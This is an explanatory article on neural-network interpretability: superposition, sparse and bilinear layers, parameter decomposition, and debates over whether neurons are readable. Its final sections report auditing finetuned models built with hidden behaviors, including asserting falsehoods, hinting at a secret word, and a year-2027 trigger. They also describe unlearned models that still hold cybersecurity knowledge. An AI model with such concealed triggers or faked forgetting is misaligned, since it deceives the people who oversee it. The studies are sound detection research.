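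This result doesn't rule out a shortage of neurons, though. The wide dense model predicted text better than the sparse one, so it may have used its extra neurons to represent extra features and still had too few. Part of the gap in scores could also come from how rarely the sparse neurons fire. Each is active on about one token in a thousand on average, and a narrow response is easier to describe than a broad one. All 35 models were trained from only one random seed.

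### What sparsity costs

Across the 35 models, the final loss L was close to

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of MLP neurons divided by 256. According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. A layer about 2.3 times as wide would make up for it, since 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3.

The sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues analyzed needed 8,192 neurons to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024, eight times as many. This is what one would expect if each dense neuron served several functions. They conclude that moderate widening can compensate for strong sparsity, but the factor of 2.3 compares two sparse layers.

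Very wide layers also have many dead neurons: 22.9% in the widest model with K = 8, compared with 3.5% in the main model. The researchers suggest borrowing from mixture-of-experts models, which widen their MLP layers with little extra compute by running only some blocks on each token. However, they say the active units in those models remain polysemantic.

### Compressing readable neurons into fewer

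The sparse model's neurons have fairly clear meanings, so Korznikov and colleagues could use them as a reference for comparing SAEs with transcoders and for watching polysemantic neurons form. For the second purpose, they trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs as one 8,192-neuron MLP layer, given the same inputs. The dense layer's normalized squared error was 7.8%, so it was a reasonably good copy.

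They then measured which dense neurons were active when each sparse neuron fired, and the reverse. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a dense neuron. These figures are consistent because the sparse layer has eight times as many neurons as the dense layer, and 20 × 8 = 160, which is close to 150.

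One dense neuron shows what the mixing looks like. The four sparse neurons that influenced it most had these roles:

- one fired on "own" and promoted words for parts of the body
- one fired on "they" and promoted verbs
- one fired on "together" and promoted "again" and "in"
- one fired on "upon" and promoted expressions of time

A researcher who saw only the dense neuron would probably call it uninterpretable, although each of the four roles is easy to describe.

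The figure of 150 probably overstates how many features a dense neuron encodes. Up to eight sparse neurons fire on every token, so the measure also counts sparse neurons that merely happened to fire at the same time. The finding that sparse neurons which often fire together also share dense neurons is hard to interpret for the same reason. They would be associated with similar dense activity even if the dense layer represented them separately.

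The weights are better evidence. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the write vectors of the associated sparse neurons, counting stronger associations more heavily. The cosine similarity between this average and the dense neuron's own write vector was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The read vectors gave a similar result. So the dense neurons' weights were approximately blends of the readable neurons' weights.

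This experiment shows, with features learned from text instead of artificial ones, that compression can turn readable neurons into polysemantic ones. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model is a compressed version of a wider, sparser one, because the researchers supplied the wider layer and trained the dense one to copy it. The copy also had both fewer neurons and no TopK step, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. A dense copy with all 8,192 neurons would show how much mixing appears without compression.

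### Sparse weights

TopK limits how many neurons can fire together. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead limit how many connections each neuron can have. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Since each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections. They also keep only about a quarter of activations nonzero.

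They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer fires on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

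The researchers also used a circuit to predict a sparse model's mistakes. The model judged how deeply nested a list was by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed too, which suggests that the sparse model had not learned an unusual method.

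In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how far this clarity extends beyond chosen tasks. They set one MLP weight to zero and had a language model describe the places where the network's predictions changed. They accepted a description if, on new text, restoring the weight only in the places described repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%.

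In one of the models from Gao and colleagues, about 15% of the nonzero weights had a short description that worked. In two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the nonzero weights still had no short description that worked.

This method adds much more to the compute needed than TopK does. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the harder tasks, some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

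A sparse model can be linked to an existing dense one by training maps between the two models' activations at each layer. In one experiment, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the map to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. This could let researchers study dense models through sparse ones, but the results so far cover only a couple of simple behaviors.

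### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without the Swish function, so each neuron's activation is simply

a = (w_gate · x)(w_up · x)

Unlike TopK, this design doesn't push features onto single neurons. Its purpose is to let researchers analyze the layer without relying on neurons. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that for any chosen direction in the residual stream, the amount the layer writes along it is

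λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x)² + …

The vectors v_i are the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights. They are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue λ_i gives the strength and sign of its vector's contribution. Researchers can calculate the eigenvectors and eigenvalues without running any text through the model. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors for "5" matched the digit's top stroke and lower part.

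Switching to bilinear layers worsens performance only slightly. In small models trained on the same stories for the same number of passes, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed about 6% less data to reach the same loss, but the difference almost vanished when training time was equal. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports basically equal results for the two designs in models with about 500 million parameters, and *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes fully bilinear transformers as comparable to standard ones on language tasks. It may also be possible to convert existing models. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the Swish function from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and its loss rose by about 0.05 after a short period of further training.

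But eigenvectors need not be easier to read than neurons. Suppose a neuron computes AND by multiplying two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its output is

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

The neuron takes a and b as separate inputs, while the two eigenvectors correspond to their sum and their difference. Pearce and colleagues found much the same pattern in a language model, in a circuit that promotes positive words when "not" occurs in a negative context. The circuit works like an AND of negation and negative sentiment, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66).

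The method also needs a meaningful output direction to start from. In a shallow model, researchers can use the directions that raise the score of a particular answer. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depended on a learned dictionary.

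## The view that the units lie in the weights

Pearce and colleagues could analyze a layer from its weights because they had simplified its activation function. Supporters of parameter decomposition want to do something similar for ordinary models. They split the trained weights into simple pieces and look for the few pieces that the model needs on each input.

### Why not decompose activations?

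Activations depend on the text as well as on the weights, so a dictionary trained on them can describe patterns in the text that don't correspond to anything in the layer's computation. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input, and all the inputs in the training data lie along ten directions, spread evenly over a half-circle. A sparse autoencoder with one latent per direction can rebuild each activation vector from a single latent, but the layer performs the same operation on all ten kinds of input.

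Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares activations to a model's thoughts and weights to its code. On this view, reading the activations doesn't explain the computations that produced them.

Transcoders describe a computation, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder's functions have a different form from the network's own, so researchers can't easily relate its latents to the weights that perform the computation. That makes it hard to edit the weights precisely, or to predict how the model will behave on text unlike the text researchers studied.

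### Splitting a weight matrix

In parameter decomposition, each component has one number for every weight in the model, and the components must add up to the original weights. In an example from a summary on Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* page, the weights that look up the fact that the sky is blue could form one component.

A component need not coincide with a neuron. Suppose a is 1 if the text is in French, b is 1 if it is a question, and both are 0 otherwise. Neuron 1 reads a + b and neuron 2 reads a. We can write W1 as the sum of two pieces:

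| Piece | Adds to neuron 1 | Adds to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | a | a |
| Question | b | 0 |
| Sum | a + b | a |

The French piece spans both neurons, and the question piece uses only part of neuron 1. For a French statement, b is 0, so we can remove the question piece without changing anything. We could also split W1 into one piece per neuron, and the pieces would still sum to W1, but a French statement would then need both pieces. The split into French and question is therefore better if we want to use few pieces per input.

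Each piece is a rank-one matrix, U Vᵀ. In W1, V determines what the piece reads from the residual stream, and U determines how much it adds to each neuron. In W2, V determines which weighted combination of neurons the piece reads, and U is the direction it writes. Several pieces can therefore contribute to one neuron's write vector.

However, splitting W1 doesn't split the nonlinearity σ. For a French question, neuron 1 applies σ to the sum of both pieces' contributions, so the split doesn't show how much of the result comes from each.

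The requirement that the pieces add up to the original also prevents the error in the copying example. Ten pieces could each copy one of the ten directions correctly, but their sum would produce outputs five times too large. For this reason, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Attribution based parameter decomposition* expected the method to treat a linear map as a single component, however many components it had available.

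### From APD to VPD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters. It then runs the network with only the sum of the k most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output. A further penalty favors components that involve few matrices and have low rank.

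APD recovered known mechanisms in toy models. One test case was the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons described earlier. Bhagat and colleagues later traced that network's advantage to accidental mixing of its inputs, so the right decomposition is less clear.

APD takes a lot of compute and memory because every component is as large as the whole model. Its gradient-based estimates of importance can also miss important components. Suppose one component adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −3, so the input is −1 and the neuron is off. Small changes to either component leave the neuron off, so both gradients are zero and both components look unimportant, even though removing the second would turn the neuron on.

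*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, keeps the same goals but tests components by removing them. It uses rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents. For a W1 with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A second network learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). SPD then replaces the matrix with

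W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ

where each m_c is a random number between g_c and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same whatever the mixture, while keeping the importances low.

A test needs to remove pieces in many combinations. In the ReLU example, the neuron stays off when both components are removed, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly suggest that neither is important. Removing only the second turns the neuron on, which shows that this conclusion is wrong.

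Goodfire announced SPD as far more stable than earlier methods, which it described as too brittle and compute-intensive to go beyond toy models. Researchers later applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that this work didn't measure how much the output changed under ablations chosen to damage it.

For its ablations, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) draws random mixtures and also uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted mixture that damages the output most. It also tracks the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Training makes this difference small and requires the model to work without it.

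Finally, VPD discourages subcomponents that serve several functions. If two rank-one subcomponents write the same vector U, their sum, U(V_1 + V_2)ᵀ, is also rank one, so limiting rank doesn't prevent them from merging. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. A merged subcomponent that is fully important on 200 tokens incurs a penalty of 200·log₂(201), or about 1,530, while two separate ones, each important on 100 of those tokens, incur a total of about 1,332.

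### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into as many as 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 stayed live, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. With every subcomponent at full strength and the remainder left out, the loss was 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance on each token raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The sparse description therefore loses much of what the model learned.

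It is also only partly robust to adversarial ablation. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the predictions moved, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging mixture and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but these figures show that some combinations of the subcomponents marked unimportant cannot be removed without greatly changing the predictions.

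On the four MLP layers, VPD predicted text better than transcoders at the same sparsity when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, although VPD's results depended less on which objective was used. VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, provided the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1.

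A better argument for VPD is that the number of live subcomponents barely changes when more are available. By a slightly different measure, it stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose from half to four times that of the main run. The number of live transcoder latents, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. This suggests that the network, rather than the dictionary size, determines how many subcomponents VPD finds.

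Bushnaq and colleagues also used some subcomponents to edit the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions. *Exploration: fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, improved performance by fine-tuning just the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Both are small demonstrations, but they test the subcomponents by their effect on the model, not just by the text that activates them.

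### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linda Linsefors, a coauthor of the VPD paper, argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that a typical transformer compresses extra features into nearly orthogonal directions in its residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features anywhere.

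Linsefors gives four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream has much more need for compression.
3. Correcting the errors is probably not worth it.
4. VPD finds fewer live MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons.

A construction by Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, helps to test the first and third reasons. They fit T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, into a network with D neurons per layer, where only z circuits are active at once. Each circuit neuron occupies several network neurons, and neurons from different circuits overlap in at most one. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the leaked signal returns as noise in the next layer. Leaving out constant factors, the typical error relative to the signal is

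√(zT) · d/D

Without sharing, the network can hold D/d circuits. If we allow an error of 10%, the formula gives a higher number with sharing only when zd is below D/100.

With 3,072 neurons per layer and four neurons per circuit, the network could hold 768 circuits without sharing neurons. Sharing raises that number to about 1,180 if five circuits are active at once and lowers it to about 295 if 20 are active. These figures are rough, but they show how interference could cancel the benefit of sharing in a layer of realistic size.

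Despite interference, sharing is still the better option with five active circuits, and the number of circuits can grow with the square of the layer's width. Hänni and colleagues showed how extra layers can correct small errors. Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction keeps noise from growing out of control by assuming that small disturbances don't affect inactive circuits, and they note that details of a working implementation may differ. Whether correction is worth the extra computation depends on how many circuits a real model uses at once, which we can't learn from either construction.

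Their analysis does weaken some of the evidence for shared neurons. The largest errors first appear in the second layer, so they don't arise in a network with only one computing layer, such as the one Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained. That network shows that training can produce a shared code, but not that the code would still work in a deep model.

The second reason fits the dimensions of real models. In the model from the VPD study, 12,288 MLP neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, which the attention layers also use. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied the resulting interference in a trained one-layer transformer. They define interference weights as connections between interpretable parts, through the stream, that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. They score each connection by how strongly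 it affects the model's outputs and whether it helps. They expect such connections because features have to share a stream with few dimensions, which agrees with Linsefors's second reason. But they also describe neurons as polysemantic, so they don't share Linsefors's view of the MLP layer.

The count behind the fourth reason is correct. The 9,972 live subcomponents are fewer than the 12,288 neurons, even with the attention subcomponents included. The second layer has 848 live subcomponents, of which 386 belong to attention. That leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices on either side of the layer's 3,072 neurons.

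However, the number of live subcomponents can differ from the number of features or computations. Bushnaq and colleagues saw hints that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. They also describe a toy network in which 64 circuits run in layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share neurons, and each group adds up to a rank-one matrix, so without the frequency penalty VPD would find eight subcomponents instead of separating the 64 circuits. The penalty favors separating them but doesn't guarantee it.

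The definition of "live" also excludes very rare mechanisms. Causal importance is at most 1, so a subcomponent needed on fewer than one token in a million can't have an average above one in a million. Elhage and colleagues based much of their case for superposition on features rarer than this, such as the names of little-known people. A 67-million-parameter model may store few such names, but the count would exclude the mechanisms for any it does store.

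### More facts than neurons

Language models seem to know far more facts than they have neurons. Linsefors raises this problem and also doubts that superposition is a useful concept in practice.

A fact may not need its own neuron. Suppose a layer has 50 neurons for professions and 50 for countries, and each active neuron adds 1 to the score of every person with that profession or from that country. If each combination of profession and country belongs to one person, these 100 neurons can identify 2,500 people, because the right person scores 2 and everyone else scores at most 1.

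The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier code that stored six features in four neurons, where each feature also had its own pair of neurons, but here the neurons have sensible meanings of their own. Whether the layer is in superposition depends on whether we count the 2,500 people or the 100 properties as its features.

Facts in real models may work partly like this. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that people can still interpret.

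The number of weights also limits storage less tightly than the number of neurons would. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for building an MLP layer without gradient descent that stores F facts in about F log F parameters, the best possible rate. In a Hebbian memory, each stored pair of input and output adds a small change to a shared set of weights. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights. If we ignore constant factors and use logarithms to base 2, that is enough for about 262,000 facts, or 85 per neuron.

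So storing many facts doesn't prove that a layer computes with more features than neurons. It doesn't support Linsefors's position either, because a layer that stores facts this way can have neurons that respond to many unrelated facts. Looking up one fact at a time also causes much less interference than running many circuits through several layers at the same time.

### Cost, settings and uniqueness

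Rank-one subcomponents removed APD's worst memory problem, but VPD still has to train a second network and search for damaging ablations. In a linkpost announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. But they demonstrated it on a model much smaller than current ones, and the sparse version of that model predicts noticeably worse than the original.

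The results may also depend on the settings. VPD's loss has five terms, each with its own coefficient, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their choices are optimal. The steady number of live subcomponents is reassuring, but two runs could produce the same number and still divide the weights differently.

The French example shows why uniqueness is a problem. Suppose every French text in the data is a question and every question is in French, so that a always equals b. We could now split W1 in another way:

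| Piece | Adds to neuron 1 | Adds to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | a + b | (a + b)/2 |
| Difference | 0 | (a − b)/2 |
| Sum | a + b | a |

The pieces still sum to the same matrix. On this data the second piece is always zero, so each French question needs one piece instead of two, and the method should select the new split. The decomposition changes even though the weights don't, because the method uses data to determine which pieces are necessary. The result therefore still depends on the choice of text, even though the pieces come from the network's own parameters.

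## The view that neurons are readable as they stand

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all require researchers to train something new before they can explain a model. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues think this step is mostly unnecessary because a model's own neurons are good enough units for explaining it. In Cammarata's account, researchers can examine a network's neurons and circuits directly and test their explanations by experiment, or they can start from a list of features they assume exist and design increasingly elaborate methods to extract them. Cammarata argues that the field settled on the second approach only because networks looked too tangled to understand directly.

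### Keys and values

The idea that neurons have readable roles is older than sparse autoencoders. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared an MLP layer to a memory that stores pairs of key and value vectors. The memory compares its input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. In an MLP layer, the rows of W1 act as the keys, the write vectors act as the values, and the neurons' activations are the weights on the values.

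The only difference is that a standard neural memory uses softmax, which turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. If three keys match an input with strengths 2, 0 and −1, softmax gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, while ReLU gives 2, 0 and 0. So the memory always returns a weighted average of its values, but an MLP layer can add several values at full strength, or none at all.

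The paper conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the text, or a set of patterns, and that the matching value represents the tokens likely to come next. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied the values more closely. A language model scores each possible next token t by multiplying the final residual stream by a vector e_t, entry by entry, and adding up the products. If a neuron with activation h and write vector w adds h·w to the stream, the score of token t changes by

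h (e_t · w)

ignoring the last rescaling step and anything later layers do in response. Researchers can therefore find out what a neuron promotes by listing the tokens with the largest e_t · w. If that number is 0.5 for some token and the activation is 2, the token's score rises by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token whose score didn't change.

Geva's group found that the tokens promoted by a single write vector often shared a concept that people could recognize. They used this finding to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost 50%. But a neuron with a readable write vector may still not be readable itself, since it may fire in contexts that have little in common.

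*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares MLP layers with learned dictionaries and calls the write vectors feature vectors. Every MLP layer already contains a dictionary in the sense that the paper's formula for the layer's output has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's decoder: a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an activation.

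### The circuit that gave superposition its name

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that turned them away from neurons. One piece of that evidence is the car circuit in InceptionV1. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had explained this circuit as the network storing "car" across several dog neurons to save space.

For that explanation to work, some later neuron has to recover the car signal. Suppose the network stores "car" by switching on four dog neurons at once, while a picture of a dog switches on only one or two. A later neuron could then compute

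ReLU(h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 − 3)

which is 1 for a car and 0 for a dog if each active neuron outputs 1. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination in this way. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit with the right shape.

The technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons actually detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as cars seen from the front. The signal then goes to later circuits for both cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because InceptionV1's training data contain many more dogs than cars, so images generated to excite the neurons tended to turn into dogs.

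The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts has a similar explanation. Olah and colleagues had ruled out a shared visual quality because the generated images showed whiskers and fur separately from shiny car fronts. Cammarata's team attribute such details to the method of generating images, which adds anything that raises the activation. They constrained it to follow the activations that real images produce, and looked for the inputs that suppress the neuron most. According to 高, the neuron responded to V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat. Round objects such as balls and wheels suppressed it.

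The foxes and fireboats are better evidence than the cats and cars because they show the neuron responding to V shapes outside the two categories that the explanation was invented to unite. The circuit result is stronger still because it concerns how the network uses the signal, not just what a person sees in a set of pictures. Correcting these examples removes evidence for superposition but doesn't show that superposition doesn't occur. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues searched language models for neurons that jointly identify phrases such as "social security", and their search didn't rely on either example.

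### Same size, same data, clearer neurons

InceptionV1's last layer was the other main reason for pessimism, because researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames architectural problems that overloaded the late layers, and weak tools that made them look harder to interpret than they were. Developers have since changed the architecture of image models to help deep layers learn. With these changes but the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

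The comparison is a good argument against the explanation that InceptionV1 simply had too few neurons. If a shortage had made the old layer unreadable, a new layer in a model of the same size should have been unreadable too. But the rise from almost no readable neurons to almost all does not measure the effect of architecture alone, because Cammarata's tools also improved between the two assessments. The better tools reportedly made many more neurons readable in the original InceptionV1 too.

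Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered coarser concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to all kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for many specific kinds.

高 reports that, in a more extreme test, Cammarata cut an early layer of the original InceptionV1 design from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream at that point, so information can't bypass the layer. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

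In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, networks with too few neurons packed unrelated features together. One reason for the difference may be the task. Suppose a layer has one neuron for ten equally common kinds of car. If the network has to reconstruct all ten features separately, as the toy models do, the best that a general car neuron can do is report each kind at a strength of 0.1. The squared error for a picture of a car is then

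(1 − 0.1)² + 9 · (0.1)² = 0.9

A neuron reserved for one kind of car has an error of 0 on that kind and 1 on the other nine, so its average error is also 0.9, and the general neuron has no advantage. But if the rest of the network only has to distinguish pictures of cars from other pictures, the general neuron makes no errors, while the specific one misses nine cars in ten.

Real networks can therefore have an option that the toy models' loss didn't reward. It works best when features belong to natural groups and later layers don't need the details. It is less useful for the names of little-known people, because recognizing a name as a scientist's doesn't identify which scientist. An image classifier also has to distinguish far fewer things than a language model, so a language model that is short of neurons may behave differently.

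### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that branch off from its existing ones. In one language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic.

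A simplified ReLU neuron shows how training could produce such a sequence. Let the first coordinate of its input indicate the letters "iy" and the second indicate the subject of home repairs:

| Text | Input | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with "iy" | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| "diy" | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| "do it yourself" | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 |

At first, the neuron's reading row is (1, 0) and its bias is −0.5, so the subject does not affect its activation and it does not fire on "do it yourself". If a stronger activation on "diy" would improve the model's predictions, gradient descent moves the row towards the input for "diy", for example by 0.6 · (1, 1), which makes it (1.6, 0.6). Even with the bias unchanged, the neuron then fires weakly on "do it yourself". From then on, training can strengthen that response directly, because only tokens on which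 a ReLU neuron fires update its reading row.

Recursive generalization and superposition both allow one neuron to respond to things that look unrelated, but for different reasons. If the network groups features only because they rarely interfere, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so the grouping reveals little. Under recursive generalization, each new use has some connection to an earlier one, and researchers can look for it. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, tracked the least readable neurons that appeared, and found that they came to respond to things reasonably close to what they already responded to.

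A patient observer can connect almost any two concepts through enough intermediate steps. 高 gives the example of a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers and eventually responds to dogs in flower fields and to green broccoli. Such a chain is persuasive only if the intermediate steps appear during training in the predicted order, and if similar chains are harder to construct for randomly chosen pairs of concepts. Researchers can check the first condition using copies of a model saved at different stages of training. "Do it yourself" meets this condition informally, since Cammarata describes the order in which the uses appeared.

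### What the 90% estimate counts

The essay's best-known numbers come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with gated neurons. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles.

| Cammarata's assessment | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
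| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

These are shares of poles, so they don't mean that 90% of neurons have only one job. A neuron whose two poles each have one main job may have two different jobs. If the two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9).

The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related subjects and seldom makes a neuron unreadable. Researchers can set the cutoff as a percentile of all activations or as a fraction of the strongest one, and Cammarata opposes a single standard for every neuron.

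Researchers also have to choose what counts as one job. Similar idioms in two languages could be one job or two. Imperfect tools can also make a neuron seem to have unrelated jobs when it doesn't. An automated check listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The check didn't detect the connection because it used only the text before each activation.

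In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. The essay reports similar results for dense models, mixture-of-experts models and models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Cammarata at one point removed the overall score but restored it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

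The 90% and the 1.7% that OpenAI reported in 2023 measure different things. OpenAI's figure depends on how well an explanation predicts the strength of a neuron's activity, while Cammarata's audits assess whether a pole's activations amount to one job. A neuron can have one job even if nobody can predict how strongly it will fire. The 90% is best treated as an expert's rough judgment until other researchers label a random sample under fixed rules. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labeling study to test the estimate.

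### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If neurons are readable, researchers should be able to use them for practical work without training another network. Shone and Dunlap tried this on open models in the second of their two posts. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the output of the J-lens, a tool that links a neuron's write vector to words the model may go on to produce.

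They used the chosen neurons' activations to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model by adding a neuron's write vector to the residual stream at a strength they chose, rather than one set by the neuron's activation. This worked about as well as trained methods.

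These are useful results for a method that needs no labels. But the researchers could choose from hundreds of thousands of neurons, so they needed only a few good ones for each task. Their success shows that a model has some readable neurons for many concepts, but it doesn't show that most of its neurons are readable.

### Auditing finetuned models

Shone and Dunlap also compared finetuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the main phase of training on text. A neuron's established meaning can therefore help reveal what finetuning changed.

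They tested this on 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that alter a model's behavior. Of these, 58 produced a hidden behavior, such as asserting falsehoods or hinting at a secret word without saying it, and 10 were harmless controls. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the models without knowing how they had been trained. It examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, for 174 audits per set (新智元, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026).

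| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs and the main direction of change from finetuning | 61% |
| Outputs, that direction and neuron readings | 75% |

One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

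Much of the rise from 40% to 75% that 新智元 emphasizes came from the finetuning direction, which doesn't require neurons to be interpretable. The neuron readings account for the last 14 percentage points, still a substantial improvement of about 25 more correct audits out of 174. Since none of the three auditors had a sparse autoencoder, the test doesn't show whether neurons are better than learned latents for this purpose. The same Claude model also graded the answers, using descriptions of how each adapter had been trained.

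A second case study concerned unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers, instead of asking for a letter, 14 of the 23 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the unlearning.

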